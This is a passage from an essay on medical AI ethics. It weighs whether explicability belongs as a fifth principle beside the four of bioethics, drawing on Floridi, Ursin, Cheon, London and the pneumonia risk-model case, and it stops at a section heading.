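Floridi and colleagues then matched the 47 principles to those of bioethics. They put privacy under non-maleficence and the EGE's principle of sustainability under beneficence. In medicine, autonomy mostly concerns a patient's right to decide about her own treatment. People who use AI, however, willingly hand some of their decisions to a machine, so autonomy here means the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

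None of the four principles covered the demand that people should understand AI's decisions and hold someone to account for them. Floridi and colleagues found this demand in all six documents, under various names, and made it a fifth principle with two parts. Intelligibility means that patients as well as engineers can understand how the AI works. Accountability means that someone is responsible for the way it works.

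This sorting could have been done differently. If privacy belongs under non-maleficence because losing it harms people, intelligibility could go there too, since errors that nobody can see also harm people. The comparison alone therefore can't prove that the four principles leave something out. Judging by the words the articles quote, only the IEEE list names both parts of the fifth principle, and Floridi and colleagues combined them into one.

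The main argument for the new principle is that AI is like a medical treatment, and that we could be either the patient who receives it or the doctor who prescribes it, depending on the circumstances. The argument is also that the situation is unequal, because a few people develop systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. A hospital doctor who uses a vendor's risk model is in both positions at once. She prescribes treatment based partly on the model's output, but she depends on the vendor much as her patient depends on her. The analogy explains well why she needs some way to question the vendor, but it doesn't show that the need is new. Medicine already has rules, such as informed consent, to protect people who depend on experts they can't check.

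### What explicability is supposed to make possible

Unlike the other four principles, explicability is an enabling principle, meaning that it makes it possible to follow other principles. Floridi and Cowls give a reason why each of the four depends on explicability, and the neural networks from the pneumonia project are a good test of these reasons. Suppose a hospital had used one of the networks to decide which patients to admit.

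Beneficence requires the network to do patients good, and its AUC would have been poor evidence of that. Researchers calculate AUC from past patients' records, where the rule that asthma lowers risk was correct. Someone who could see the rule might have predicted the danger before the network advised on any patients.

For non-maleficence, the timing matters most. A hospital that monitored deaths might eventually have noticed a problem, but only after sending asthmatic patients home, and only if someone counted them separately.

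Respect for autonomy applies to both the patient's choice and the doctor's. A patient with asthma who hears that a computer rates her as low risk may agree to go home. She might refuse if she knew that earlier patients had done well because of the intensive care she is about to miss. Her doctor must choose whether to let the network decide, and Floridi and Cowls argue that this choice must rest on knowing how the AI would act in our place. In this case, the network would have done the opposite of what most doctors would do.

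Floridi and Cowls stress that justice requires people to know whom to hold accountable when something goes badly wrong, which requires an adequate understanding of why it happened. If a patient with asthma died at home, her family might blame the vendor for a faulty product. They might think differently if they found out that the network had accurately learned a pattern from hospital records, but the hospital had used the network for a purpose the records could not support.

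So understanding the network would have helped with every principle. Floridi and Cowls want to show further that the four principles can't work without explicability, but their argument about the first two has a gap. They argue that those two require people to know how an AI is in fact helping or harming society. Intelligibility provides knowledge of how the network works, but a clinical trial could measure its effects without that knowledge. If half the hospitals in a region used the network and half did not, researchers could compare the death rates.

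Even so, a trial might have found fewer deaths overall and missed the extra deaths among asthmatic patients, unless the researchers had decided to examine that group. A patient has dozens of features that might matter, and far more combinations of them. Researchers who know how the network works can tell which groups to check first. This is a good reason to want intelligibility, but it shows only that intelligibility makes the other principles easier to follow. Accurate medical records also make those principles easier to follow, and nobody proposes record-keeping as a fifth principle.

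### Whether widespread support shows a need

The principle spread quickly. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used all five principles in a December 2018 draft. Its final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, kept explicability but no longer listed beneficence separately. According to Floridi and Cowls, these guidelines influenced the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which reached 42 countries. The World Health Organization's six principles for AI in health, published in 2021, include one on transparency, explainability and intelligibility, and another on responsibility and accountability.

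These bodies had different requirements. The EU group accepted that people can't always explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases it allowed other measures, such as keeping traceable records, auditing the system and telling people openly what the system can do. A hospital could therefore satisfy the EU version of explicability with a model that no one can explain. French radiologists were much stricter. In a white paper that Ursin and colleagues describe, they held that a doctor must not use an algorithm, even for a second opinion, if she can't explain its result to the patient.

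These bodies did not arrive at explicability independently. Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the EU expert group, whose guidelines then influenced the OECD. Their agreement is good evidence that the idea was persuasive and that its proponents were well placed to promote it, but it does not count as three separate discoveries of the same gap in ethics.

The most widely cited figure comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who sorted the contents of 84 sets of AI guidelines into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common and appeared in 73 of the 84 sets. The category combines eight kinds of demand, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, so a guideline could count towards the 73 by recommending that companies disclose what data they use. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the number of guidelines that call for AI to explain its outputs.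 Ursin and colleagues describe it as the number concerned with "communicating to patients how results were achieved", which is much narrower than what Jobin and colleagues counted. Few of the 84 documents are about medicine.

The sample also overlaps with the evidence Floridi and colleagues had already used. It contains all six of their documents, along with the AI4People article and the EU guidelines. Effy Vayena co-wrote both the AI4People article and the survey.

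Even a perfect count could show only that many people share a concern. The same survey found freedom and autonomy in 34 of the 84 guidelines, beneficence in 41 and privacy in 47. If frequency decided what counts as a principle, bioethicists would have to put privacy ahead of respect for autonomy. Beauchamp and Childress instead defended the original four principles by arguing that people with different moral theories could accept them, and by showing how the principles apply to cases.

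The reasons guideline writers give for transparency are more informative than the total. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines mainly present transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, and sometimes as a way to meet legal requirements or build trust. Most of these writers therefore want transparency for the sake of something else, which supports the claim that explicability enables other principles but doesn't show that it should be a principle itself. Jobin and colleagues also suggest that transparency may be so common because it is "proethical", a condition that enables or impairs ethical principles without being one. They take this idea from a 2009 article by Matteo Turilli and Floridi himself.

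Floridi may not have contradicted himself. Explicability includes accountability, and people plausibly have a duty to answer to others for what they do, even when answering prevents no harm. But this defence makes accountability a stronger candidate for a principle than intelligibility, which keeps the supporting role that transparency had in 2009. Károly's argument for a new ethics rests mainly on the lack of intelligibility.

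Adding a fifth principle to medical ethics also needs a separate argument. Floridi and colleagues borrowed the four principles from bioethics to build an ethics for AI in general, and they did not ask bioethicists to revise their list. When an algorithm rejects a loan application, the applicant may have no professional who owes her an explanation. A patient usually has one, along with medical records and a right to refuse treatment. A principle that fills a gap in banking might therefore repeat what medicine already requires, and Ursin and colleagues conclude that the original four are sufficient for medicine.

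### One principle or three

Others object that one new principle is too few. In *A comparative assessment and synthesis of twenty ethics codes on AI*, Loi, Heitz and Christen (2020) analysed in depth 20 of the more than 80 codes then in existence. They arrived at seven principles: the four from bioethics, plus control, transparency and accountability. Like Floridi, they had helped write such guidance; all three were on the editorial team of the Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services' *Code of Ethics for Data-Based Value Creation* (2020).

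Their extra principles correspond to three kinds of action that they found in the codes: controlling and documenting, informing, and assigning responsibility. For a hospital's risk model, control might mean that staff can override the model and that the hospital records every update. For transparency, the hospital might tell patients that it uses the model and what information goes into it. The hospital would satisfy accountability by naming someone who answers for the model's mistakes.

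The case for separating them is that a hospital can do any one of them without the others. A vendor could accept full responsibility for a model that its own engineers don't understand. A university could publish every detail of a model and leave nobody in charge of it. A doctor may be able to overrule a program without knowing when she should. If they were all grouped under explicability, the vendor could advertise its model as partly explicable, and a patient would learn very little from that.

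Floridi and Cowls's worry about the growing number of principles suggests the reply that a short list is easier to remember and to compare with other lists, and that people can add detail when they apply it to a particular industry. AI4People did this by making separate recommendations for explanations to individuals, scrutiny in court, audits and compensation. The reply is partly reasonable, but seven principles are not much harder to remember than five. Combining different demands also allows the selective choice that Floridi and Cowls feared to happen within a single principle, because an organisation can choose whichever half of explicability is easier to meet and claim to respect the whole.

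The EU expert group has a single principle of explicability, but its requirements for developers list human oversight, transparency and accountability separately. These three requirements are very close to the three principles that Loi and colleagues wanted.

The two sides also largely agree on the purpose of their additions, though their lists differ in length. Loi and colleagues call their additions "procedural" and say that these activities support the promotion or protection of the other values, which is nearly the same enabling role that Floridi and Cowls give to explicability. The longer list is better for a hospital writing a policy because it makes each omission visible. The choice matters less for moral theory, since the additions on either list help people follow the original four principles.

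### A duty that can give way

Floridi and colleagues left open how binding the principle of explicability is. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) points out that it could be an absolute requirement, a recommendation, or a ban on opaque AI in certain settings. Cheon proposes that it is a prima facie duty, like the four principles of bioethics. On this view, people who build and use machine learning in morally significant situations ought to make it explicable unless they have a good enough reason not to.

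Cheon gives several examples of such reasons. A more accurate diagnosis may matter more to a patient than an explanation, and an emergency service may not have time to produce one. A full account of why an employer rejected a job applicant might reveal private information. Explicability can also conflict with fairness when a simple, readable model relies on features that correlate closely with race or gender. In Cheon's view, the legitimacy of such a trade-off depends on whether the people affected accept or consent to it. This condition is hard to meet in an emergency, so in medicine it would probably require some form of public agreement in advance.

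Treating explicability as a prima facie duty solves a problem in Károly's proposal, which seemed to ban the most advanced medical systems if nobody could explain them. The duty counts against using such a system without ruling it out. But a prima facie duty need not be a principle on the same level as the other four. Doctors' duty of confidentiality can also give way to stronger reasons, for instance when a patient threatens to kill someone, and Beauchamp and Childress treat it as a more specific rule that their principles support. Cheon likewise describes explicability as a means to more fundamental values.

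Cheon is more precise than Floridi and colleagues about who should receive explanations, and why. The people who use a system need them for their own autonomy. A doctor who doesn't know when a skin-cancer program is likely to be wrong can't really choose whether to follow it. Cheon argues that the people a decision affects also need explanations, so that they have good grounds for trusting it. Some critics, including the philosopher Scott Robbins, would limit explanations to the system's users.

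Trust in this sense is more than expecting something to work. Cheon borrows an account on which a trustworthy person is competent and also treats your reliance on her as a reason to do what you rely on her to do. Software can't meet the second condition, so people trust or distrust a whole arrangement of designers, doctors, tests and regulators. People judged by an algorithm expect this arrangement to treat them fairly, and Cheon thinks nobody can confirm that it does while the basis of the algorithm's decisions remains hidden. This goes a little too far, because auditors who don't know how a program works can still compare how often it rejects men and women. But they can't tell a rejected person whether the decision in her case had a good basis.

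Cheon also accepts an exception to the duty to explain. Doctors prescribe some pills although nobody knows how they work, and no one needs to explain the mechanism if the pills have proved safe and effective and doctors know when to use them. The duty arises only when opacity threatens justified trust or the user's control. Cheon's main examples are sentencing, job interviews and predictive policing, where people expect a fair process as well as a correct result, so it is unclear how much of the duty remains in medicine.

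That probably depends on what the program does. One that looks for fractures in X-rays is fairly similar to the pill, because the patient wants the right answer from it. The pneumonia model would have helped to decide who got a hospital bed, so in that respect it is more like a program that approves loans. A patient sent home on the basis of its prediction could reasonably ask why others were admitted ahead of her, even if the model was usually right.

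## The case that bioethics already covers opaque AI

A patient whose hospital sends her home while others get a bed can demand a reason without mentioning explicability. She can complain that the decision may harm her, that nobody told her what it was based on, or that it treated her unfairly. Ursin and two colleagues in medical ethics at Ulm University in Germany argue that familiar complaints like these cover everything that explicability would require in medicine. If they are right, bioethics doesn't need to add explicability as a fifth principle.

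They use "explicability" to mean more than transparency, which mostly forbids doctors from withholding information. Explicability also requires doctors to make sure that the patient understands how they reached a finding and what it implies.

### What radiologists asked for

Ursin and colleagues studied radiology because AI was further advanced there than in most of medicine, and US regulators had cleared more than 80 algorithms for use in the field. In October 2020 they searched a medical database for white papers on AI by radiological associations. The search returned 97 records, and they kept seven documents, all from 2018 to 2020. All seven gave the opacity of AI systems as a reason for wanting something like explicability. The table lists the other reasons.

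| Association | What it asked for | Reasons besides opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Association of Radiologists, 2018 | Understanding (implied) | Radiologists must know a system's value, weaknesses and possible errors |
| French radiology community, 2018 | Transparency, comprehensibility, intelligibility, demonstrability | Finding out why harm occurred; justifying diagnoses; quality and safety |
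| Canadian Association of Radiologists, 2019 | Transparency | Fear of suspicion and public backlash; disclosure of financial interests |
| Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, 2019 | Transparency, explainability, interpretability | Radiologists must be able to interpret the basis of a result and explain how it can affect care |
| European Society of Radiology, 2019 | Understanding (implied) | Radiologists must know how and why a decision came about |
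| Seven European and North American societies, 2019 | Transparency, interpretability, explainability | Trust among patients and doctors; consent to automated decisions under EU data law |
| International and European radiographers' bodies, 2020 | Understanding (implied) | Avoiding errors; making decisions |

These associations wanted different things. When the Canadian radiologists asked for transparency in 2019, they partly meant that people should disclose financial interests in commercial systems, which wouldn't help anyone understand an output. The European Society of Radiology borrowed Asimov's three laws and turned the First Law into a demand that AI tools achieve the best possible diagnosis. But the associations agreed that radiologists are responsible for their patients, so they must be able to explain decisions and check that the AI helps.

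Ursin and colleagues separate the reasons that justify explicability from those that only explain its popularity. A radiological association might ask for explicability because it is already in EU law or another body's guidelines, but that doesn't show that doctors owe it to patients. A program's opacity doesn't justify the demand either, unless someone says what is wrong with using an opaque program. The remaining reasons include avoiding errors, informing patients and justifying diagnoses.

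None of the seven documents cited a five-principle framework or explicitly mentioned the four principles of bioethics. Ursin and colleagues, not the documents, matched the reasons to the four principles. Floridi and colleagues had sorted a different set of documents in much the same way and found something the four principles didn't cover, so neither exercise can settle the question. Seven documents from one specialty also can't rule out reasons for explicability that fall outside the four principles. The case for four principles has to rest on whether people can derive the duty to explain from them.

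### Deriving a duty to explain from the four principles

Ursin and colleagues derive most of the duty from non-maleficence. Written out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Doctors must not expose patients to harm that they could reasonably avoid.
2. An opaque program makes some errors that doctors can't recognise from the output alone.
3. Doctors who understand how the program reached an output can catch some of these errors.
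4. So doctors should use programs that they can understand, where such programs are available.

Only the first line is a moral principle. The second and third are claims about programs and doctors that together specify the principle for a new kind of case. The duty therefore depends on the third line being true. If explanations turned out not to help doctors catch errors, non-maleficence would no longer require them.

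Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe a model that researchers at Mount Sinai hospital built to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays. It did very well there but badly elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for its high-risk intensive care patients. Developers can find such mistakes early with methods that show which parts of an image drive a prediction. Trying the model at another hospital also exposed the problem, but developers can't tell what to fix from a fall in accuracy alone. Amann and colleagues add that explanations help mostly with systematic errors like this one and much less with random errors.

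"Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare: a multidisciplinary perspective" examines the four principles of bioethics (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice) and finds that each supports explainability. Effy Vayena, who co-wrote it, had also co-written the AI4People article that proposed explicability as a fifth principle, so the two approaches may be closer than they look.

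Some writers, such as the philosopher Alex John London, think accuracy matters more than explanation. Amann and colleagues accept that doctors often rely on treatments because experience suggests that they work, but they don't think this excuses doctors from giving an explanation when one is possible. They call this duty prima facie, as Cheon does. Elsewhere they call explainability a necessary characteristic of AI in clinics, but their argument doesn't support this, because a prima facie duty can be overridden.

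Respect for autonomy requires doctors to obtain informed consent, which Ursin and colleagues break down into five elements: the doctor discloses the relevant information, and the patient can understand it, chooses voluntarily, is competent to decide, and makes a decision. An opaque program threatens disclosure, because the doctor may be unable to tell the patient how the program reached its recommendation.

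How much a doctor needs to disclose is unclear. Amann and colleagues compare AI with an MRI scan, where the patient needs to know the core principles and the risks but not every detail. They think a doctor should at least be able to say what information a program takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor can say all this about an opaque model. Few patients who consent to a scan could explain magnetic resonance, and an opponent of a new ethics of robots could add that patients have always had a right to know which technology their doctors use and what its risks are, but not how it works inside.

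Consent therefore seems to require less than a full explanation, but it does require some facts that a hospital might not think to mention. Amann and colleagues point out that a program designed to maximise survival may give poor advice to a patient who cares more about reducing her suffering. They conclude that she needs to understand which variables are important in the program. She does need to know its goal, but the developers know what they trained the program to predict and could state it in the manual. She could then discount the advice even if nobody could interpret the program's weights.

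Autonomy can also justify explanations that make no difference to treatment. Ursin and colleagues observe that a patient may want to understand her condition, and how others assessed it, even if no one can treat it. A doctor who dismissed her question because the answer would not affect her treatment would fail to respect her as someone capable of understanding her own life.

Ursin and colleagues derive another part of the duty from justice, using the philosopher Rainer Forst's idea of a right to justification. Where people have agreed on a set of rights, anyone who doesn't get a protected good she could reasonably expect, such as health care, can demand to know why. This applies to the patient who didn't get a bed.

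However, justifying a decision differs from explaining it. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes motivating reasons, for which someone acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. Explanations require motivating reasons, but justifications need only normative ones. The paper concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Suppose the hospital tells the patient that her oxygen level is normal, that her fever is falling and that people in her condition usually recover at home. These facts may justify sending her home even if nobody knows how the program calculated her score.

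But good normative reasons can also serve as a pretext. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race may be able to point to a real gap in her experience. If a program ranked the patient low for a bad reason and the hospital then looked for a good one and found it, she would still have a legitimate complaint, because the hospital might have found an equally good reason to admit her. So justice gives the hospital a reason to investigate how the program ranks people, but it doesn't always entitle the patient to an account of the program's internal steps.

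Amann and colleagues use justice mainly to argue that explanations help people find discrimination. One American health care program gave white patients priority over equally sick black patients. Researchers traced this to its use of treatment costs to measure medical need. They needed to know what the developers had designed the program to predict, but they didn't need to follow each calculation.

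The argument from beneficence is the least convincing. Amann and colleagues are right that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque program has little to help her decide whether she or the program is wrong, and that she may follow it just to avoid blame. But they find it hard to imagine how any black box could satisfy beneficence. If a trial showed that a black box saved more patients than doctors did without it, beneficence would be the main argument for using it.

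Even with these weaknesses, the derivation challenges a premise Károly's argument needs, that existing ethics can't guide or judge decisions that nobody can explain. Ursin and colleagues agree that unexplained decisions are a problem, but they draw that conclusion from existing ethics. If non-maleficence, autonomy and justice all count against using a program that nobody understands, then those principles already guide decisions about whether to use it.

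### Why not add more principles

Ursin and colleagues give several reasons for stopping at four principles. Beauchamp and Childress now base their principles on common morality, the norms they take to hold universally. A principle for one kind of software would make this already debatable claim harder to defend. Each added principle also dilutes the others and makes it harder to see how they interact. Such lists can grow long, with proposals for seven principles in public health, ten in global health nursing and sixteen for AI in nuclear medicine.

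Their test for a new principle is whether at least one of the four already covers it. Applied strictly, this test would have excluded non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, which is itself one of the four. The Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics from the late 1970s, had three principles: respect for persons, justice, and beneficence, which included avoiding harm. Beauchamp and Childress made non-maleficence a separate principle with good reason, because the duty not to injure people is usually stricter than the duty to help them. For example, a doctor may not kill a patient and use the organs to save two others.

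So a norm can overlap with an existing principle and still deserve to be a separate principle if it works differently when duties conflict. Defenders of explicability would have to show that it works differently in such cases.

Ursin and colleagues limit their conclusion to medicine, where a doctor has a duty to inform the patient and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

### Whether explainability can be a principle at all

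Other critics apply the argument to AI ethics as a whole, based on what counts as a principle. For Beauchamp and Childress, a principle is a general norm that guides and evaluates conduct and supports other moral standards. "Do not cause harm" fits this description. If someone proposes the norm "make algorithms as explainable as possible", we can ask what the explanations are for, and the answer will probably mention preventing harm, treating people fairly or letting them make their own choices.

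These critics think explainability can matter morally in two ways without being a principle. It can be an epistemic requirement, something people must know before they can follow a principle, or it can be a duty they derive by interpreting a principle for a particular case. Similarly, drivers must see the road to avoid hitting people, and the duty not to injure others implies a duty to keep the windscreen clean. Visibility is not considered a principle of ethics, even though driving blind is seriously wrong.

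The critics call explainability a new dimension of ethical concern, believe it is often ethically required, and accept that people sometimes value it for its own sake. But they deny that it has the same status as the four principles, or that a lack of explainability can by itself rule out an algorithm. In their view, anyone who objects to an opaque system must say which of the four principles it threatens.

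The critics treat beneficence separately because it can favour the opaque system, as it did in the pneumonia project. They describe the choice between an accurate program and a readable one as a conflict between beneficence and whichever older principle makes the explanation important, which in that project was non-maleficence. Describing it as a conflict between beneficence and explainability would suggest that explainability is a principle too.

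Their argument about justice is weaker. They claim that even the most basic rule of justice, to treat equals equally, requires some explainability, because otherwise people couldn't know whether an algorithm met this rule. But auditors can find some unequal treatment without an explanation, for instance by comparing a program's outputs for pairs of records that differ only in the patient's race. This test will miss some unfairness, since a postcode can indicate race.

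### The reply from mid-level principles

Defenders of a fifth principle answer that the critics set too high a standard for principles. Beauchamp and Childress's early principles were mid-level, lying between abstract moral theories and decisions about particular patients. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, and Kantians think people have duties whatever the consequences, but both could accept "do no harm" for different reasons. According to the bioethicist Søren Holm, by the fourth edition of their textbook Beauchamp and Childress were deriving the principles from common morality instead.

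The critics' definition fits the later version better. On the earlier version, a norm can qualify as a principle because it mediates between theories and practice, even if it isn't among the most general norms. The defenders think explicability does this. In their view, any plausible moral theory requires professionals to understand what they are working with if they are to answer for the results, and explicability turns this shared requirement into a demand on people who build and use medical AI.

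Defenders of explicability compare it with the "mutuality principle", which Joseph DeMarco proposed in 2005. Under this principle, people should make the basic moral values support one another. They should try to prevent conflicts between principles, not just regret them or compensate the losers afterwards. For the tuberculosis patient who refuses to stay in isolation, the clinic would look for an arrangement that protects both his freedom and other people's safety, perhaps isolation at home with daily visits and sick pay. DeMarco argues that mutuality doesn't follow from the four principles because it concerns how they relate to one another. The defenders make a similar argument about explicability, which concerns the conditions for applying and fulfilling the other four.

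The comparison does answer one objection, because if mutuality is a principle, then a norm can exist to support other principles and still be one itself. But mutuality is only DeMarco's proposal, and Beauchamp and Childress still have four principles in their eighth edition. Mutuality also requires something that none of those four requires. It's much less clear that explicability does, since Ursin and colleagues derived a duty to explain from those four alone.

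The idea of a mid-level principle is also too broad. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that surgeons should wash their hands, and that norm connects theory with practice too. If that is enough to make a norm a principle, bioethics will have dozens of them. It is also doubtful that every plausible theory implies, as the defenders think, that using tools one knows one can't understand is reckless. A utilitarian would recommend such a tool if good trials showed that it saved lives.

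### What the two sides would have people do

If this dispute is about more than the word "principle", one side should accept a duty that the other rejects. The likeliest candidates turn out to be common ground:

- Doctors should be able to explain how an AI system reached a result that they use. Ursin and colleagues require this of radiologists, and a principle of explicability would require it too.
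- Developers should build systems that doctors can understand. Ursin and colleagues think that doctors can insist on this because of their own duty to avoid harm. Defenders of the fifth principle make the same demand of developers directly.
- Patients should be able to demand reasons when they don't get care that they could reasonably expect. Ursin and colleagues base this on justice, and Floridi and colleagues would include it under accountability.
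- Hospitals should not use completely opaque systems on patients. Ursin and colleagues conclude that AI in clinics must provide a certain degree of explicability, although they leave it to further research to say how much.

The last item shows that the four-principle view can be strict. Ursin and colleagues think bioethics already covers opaque AI, but they would restrict its use about as much as the defenders of a fifth principle would.

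One possible exception is a system that is opaque but harms nobody, treats everyone fairly and respects everyone's choices. The critics suggest that a program for timing traffic lights may come close. If explicability is a principle in its own right, the people who run this program have at least some duty to make it explainable. The critics see no obvious problem with leaving it unexplained, though they doubt that anyone could be sure it was harmless without some understanding of it. Even the defenders would struggle to justify the duty, because they value explicability for enabling people to follow the other four principles, and here nobody is failing to follow them. To justify it, they would have to say that people deserve explanations for their own sake, and Ursin and colleagues already attribute that kind of value to autonomy and justice.

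So the dispute is mostly about the word "explicability", but using it could still influence decisions. Suppose a hospital committee is considering an accurate but opaque program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The committee notes under non-maleficence that the program may contain hidden errors. If explicability is also on its list, it may count the same risk twice and reject a program that would have saved lives. With only the four principles, it might never ask whether anyone can explain the program, and it could miss the risk. A committee could avoid both mistakes by including questions about explanations under non-maleficence, autonomy and justice.

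### AI and earlier claims to special treatment

The argument over a fifth principle is part of a wider debate about whether AI needs its own ethics. In *What Should ChatGPT Mean for Bioethics?*, Cohen (2023) argued that many of the issues ChatGPT raises resemble those of earlier medical AI, including data ownership, patient consent to data use, whether the data represents everyone, and privacy. Existing work in bioethics therefore provides a strong starting point.

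Cohen also identified a few "new-ish" issues, which may not be new but matter much more for ChatGPT than for other medical AI. They include medical deepfakes, environmental effects, the power of the few companies that control the underlying models, and whether people have a right to know they are dealing with an AI. That last issue matters more for chatbots because they can write directly to patients, who may believe a nurse is answering. Programs that read scans send their results to a radiologist, so patients rarely mistake them for people. Deceiving patients in this way already violates the principles of honesty and informed consent, but hospitals now need a disclosure rule that they hardly needed before.

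Some bioethicists replied that Cohen had said too little about explainability and responsibility, and that a general-purpose model raises unfamiliar problems. Developers built earlier medical programs for particular tasks and with medical privacy standards in mind, whereas people use ChatGPT for recipes as well as diagnoses. The source of bias is also harder to find in a chatbot. Researchers could trace the bias in the program that favoured white patients to its use of treatment costs as a measure of medical need, but a chatbot has no single measure of need to check.

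This difference makes specification harder. The pneumonia researchers could turn "do no harm" into a definite rule because they knew which patients their model would assess and what decision it would inform. Nobody can write one definite rule for a model that people might ask about anything. A hospital can still write separate rules for the uses it permits, such as drafting discharge letters, and forbid the rest. But it can't control how patients use a chatbot at home, where the duty to do no harm falls mainly on the company that offers the chatbot. The principles still apply there, but bioethics has mostly specified them for professionals.

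Ho (2023), in *Generative AI and the Foregrounding of Epistemic Injustice in Bioethics*, draws attention to a different concept, epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their capacity as knowers. A doctor commits it if he dismisses a woman's account of her pain because he thinks women exaggerate, and a hospital might do so if its staff believed an AI summary of her symptoms over what she told them. The concept describes this wrong more precisely than "justice" does, but it doesn't need a separate principle, since justice and respect for autonomy both explain why the staff should listen to her.

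Exceptionalism is bioethicists' term for the view that a new disease or technology needs special rules. They argued about it long before ChatGPT, in debates about HIV, then genetics, then brain imaging. Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov, in *Role of exceptionalism in the evolution of bioethical regulation*, connect it with phenomena that people don't yet fully understand and whose regulation might carry risks. The word tends to appear late, when critics start to argue that strict special rules have become obsolete. AI has now reached this point too, judging by the title of *The Perils of AI over-Exceptionalism in Healthcare* (2025), which appeared in the same journal as Cohen's article.

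The genetics debate shows how a claim to uniqueness can fail. As Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov recount, an American task force on genetic information and insurance examined the claim that genetic information is unique in 1993. Like genetic tests, other medical tests can predict a patient's future health, and a diagnosis of an infectious disease can matter to her relatives. People may suffer stigma because of their genes, but they also suffer it because of their race or gender. Murray, who served on the task force, traces the idea of genetic exceptionalism back to it in *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?* and notes that people were calling for the idea to be abandoned when it was barely 21 years old.

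Neuroethics is the closest comparison with a new ethics of robots, because its supporters also wanted a separate field. In an article that helped found neuroethics, Judy Illes and Eric Racine compared brain imaging with genetic testing. They noted that both produce complex data in which it is hard to tell a rare variation from a sign of disease. But they argued that brain imaging needed special treatment because cultural assumptions would affect how people interpret the images, not because the data were complex. Commentators agreed that the technology gave old questions about personal identity new practical importance, but they denied that brain imaging was unique and saw no need to separate neuroethics from bioethics.

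Neuroethics became a separate field anyway, with its own journals. A field can be useful because its subject requires special knowledge, even if it shares its moral principles with other fields. By that standard, medical AI could well have its own field of ethics, staffed by people who understand both machine learning and hospitals. But that would be a much smaller change than Károly's argument suggests, and it wouldn't show that the old principles had failed.

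Károly's reason is also unusual among these claims. HIV received special rules because people who tested positive faced severe discrimination, and the case for genetic exceptionalism relied mainly on a similar fear of what others would do with a test result. Károly appeals mostly to the difficulty of understanding how a machine works, a reason Illes and Racine did not think sufficient for brain imaging. His case would be closer to the earlier ones if he could show that opacity exposes some patients to a wrong that existing rules don't prevent.

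Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov think exceptionalism is useful early on, when people face something unfamiliar and the existing rules may not fit, but does more harm than good once a systematic approach exists. They think more specific exceptions should then replace it. For opaque AI, this would support temporary special treatment. A hospital might at first refuse every program its doctors can't explain. Once it had learned how to test such programs, it could replace the ban with separate requirements for each use, with much stricter ones for a program that allocates beds than for one that looks for fractures.

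## The case for judging AI by reliability instead of explanation

A hospital that can test an opaque program may not need an explanation of how it works. If the program passes good tests, doctors know how often it is right, which may be what matters most to their patients. Alex John London holds roughly this view, and Amann and colleagues tried to answer his doubts about explanation. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London complains that clinicians keep overestimating their own ability at diagnosis and prediction, even though statistical methods often outperform them.

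### Medicine that works for unknown reasons

In 2019 London turned this complaint into an argument about explanation. We expect experts to explain their advice because some of them can. A structural engineer can tell a client why a bridge needs steel of a certain thickness, because engineers understand the forces well enough to calculate them. Doctors know much less about the body. One of London's examples is lithium, which doctors have prescribed as a mood stabiliser for over half a century. They have good evidence that it works, but nobody is certain why. A psychiatrist who withheld it until researchers found the mechanism would leave patients ill for no benefit.

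Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting clear and plausible explanations. For a long time they preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic surgery for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to disprove this. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many experts expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people had more lung cancer and a higher death rate than the comparison group.

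London concludes that where medicine lacks causal knowledge, careful testing should count for more than explanation. A hospital that picks the less accurate of two models will miss more disease, so it needs evidence that the choice benefits patients in some other way. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no such evidence.

He doesn't think a high score on old records is enough. He wants regulators to limit each model to specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers should test it on data from varied places and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. Before hospitals adopt it, a trial should compare it with current care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits should continue afterwards.

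Caruana (2017), who helped to train the original pneumonia networks, took a different view in a talk. He imagined a model trained on a million patients that reached an AUC of 0.95 on test data, and asked whether it was safe to use. He said no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit the model. London would also say no, but because nobody has tried the model in practice, and would want the hospital to run a trial.

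London also interprets the pneumonia case differently. He argues that the rule linking asthma to lower risk accurately predicted who would die given the care that hospitals normally provide. It became dangerous only when people wanted to use it to decide who needed that care. He thinks the case shows that people need to know which questions a dataset can answer and use a model only for those. A hospital could safely have used the same network to find patients who were likely to die despite standard treatment and might need more.

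This correctly identifies the error but leaves out how people found it. The researchers saw the asthma rule and realised that their data couldn't answer the question about admission. Someone who thought hard about how hospitals treat pneumonia might have predicted the problem without seeing any rule. But researchers found the similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease only two decades later, in a model that people could read.

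London also warns that readable models can mislead people into treating associations as causes. He mentions a system that linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of hospital readmission. Doctors who learn this still don't know what the negative result indicates or how to keep the patient out of hospital. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of research and clinical practice, similarly says that post hoc explanations do not by themselves establish causes or biological mechanisms.

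Results from one hospital are a weaker guide to the next for a diagnostic model than for a drug such as lithium. Lithium is the same substance everywhere and acts on bodies that are mostly alike, while the model works from records, which depend on local equipment, habits and forms. Even with lithium, doctors supplement the evidence from past trials by checking patients' blood regularly, because a harmful dose is not far above an effective one.

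### Robbins's dilemma

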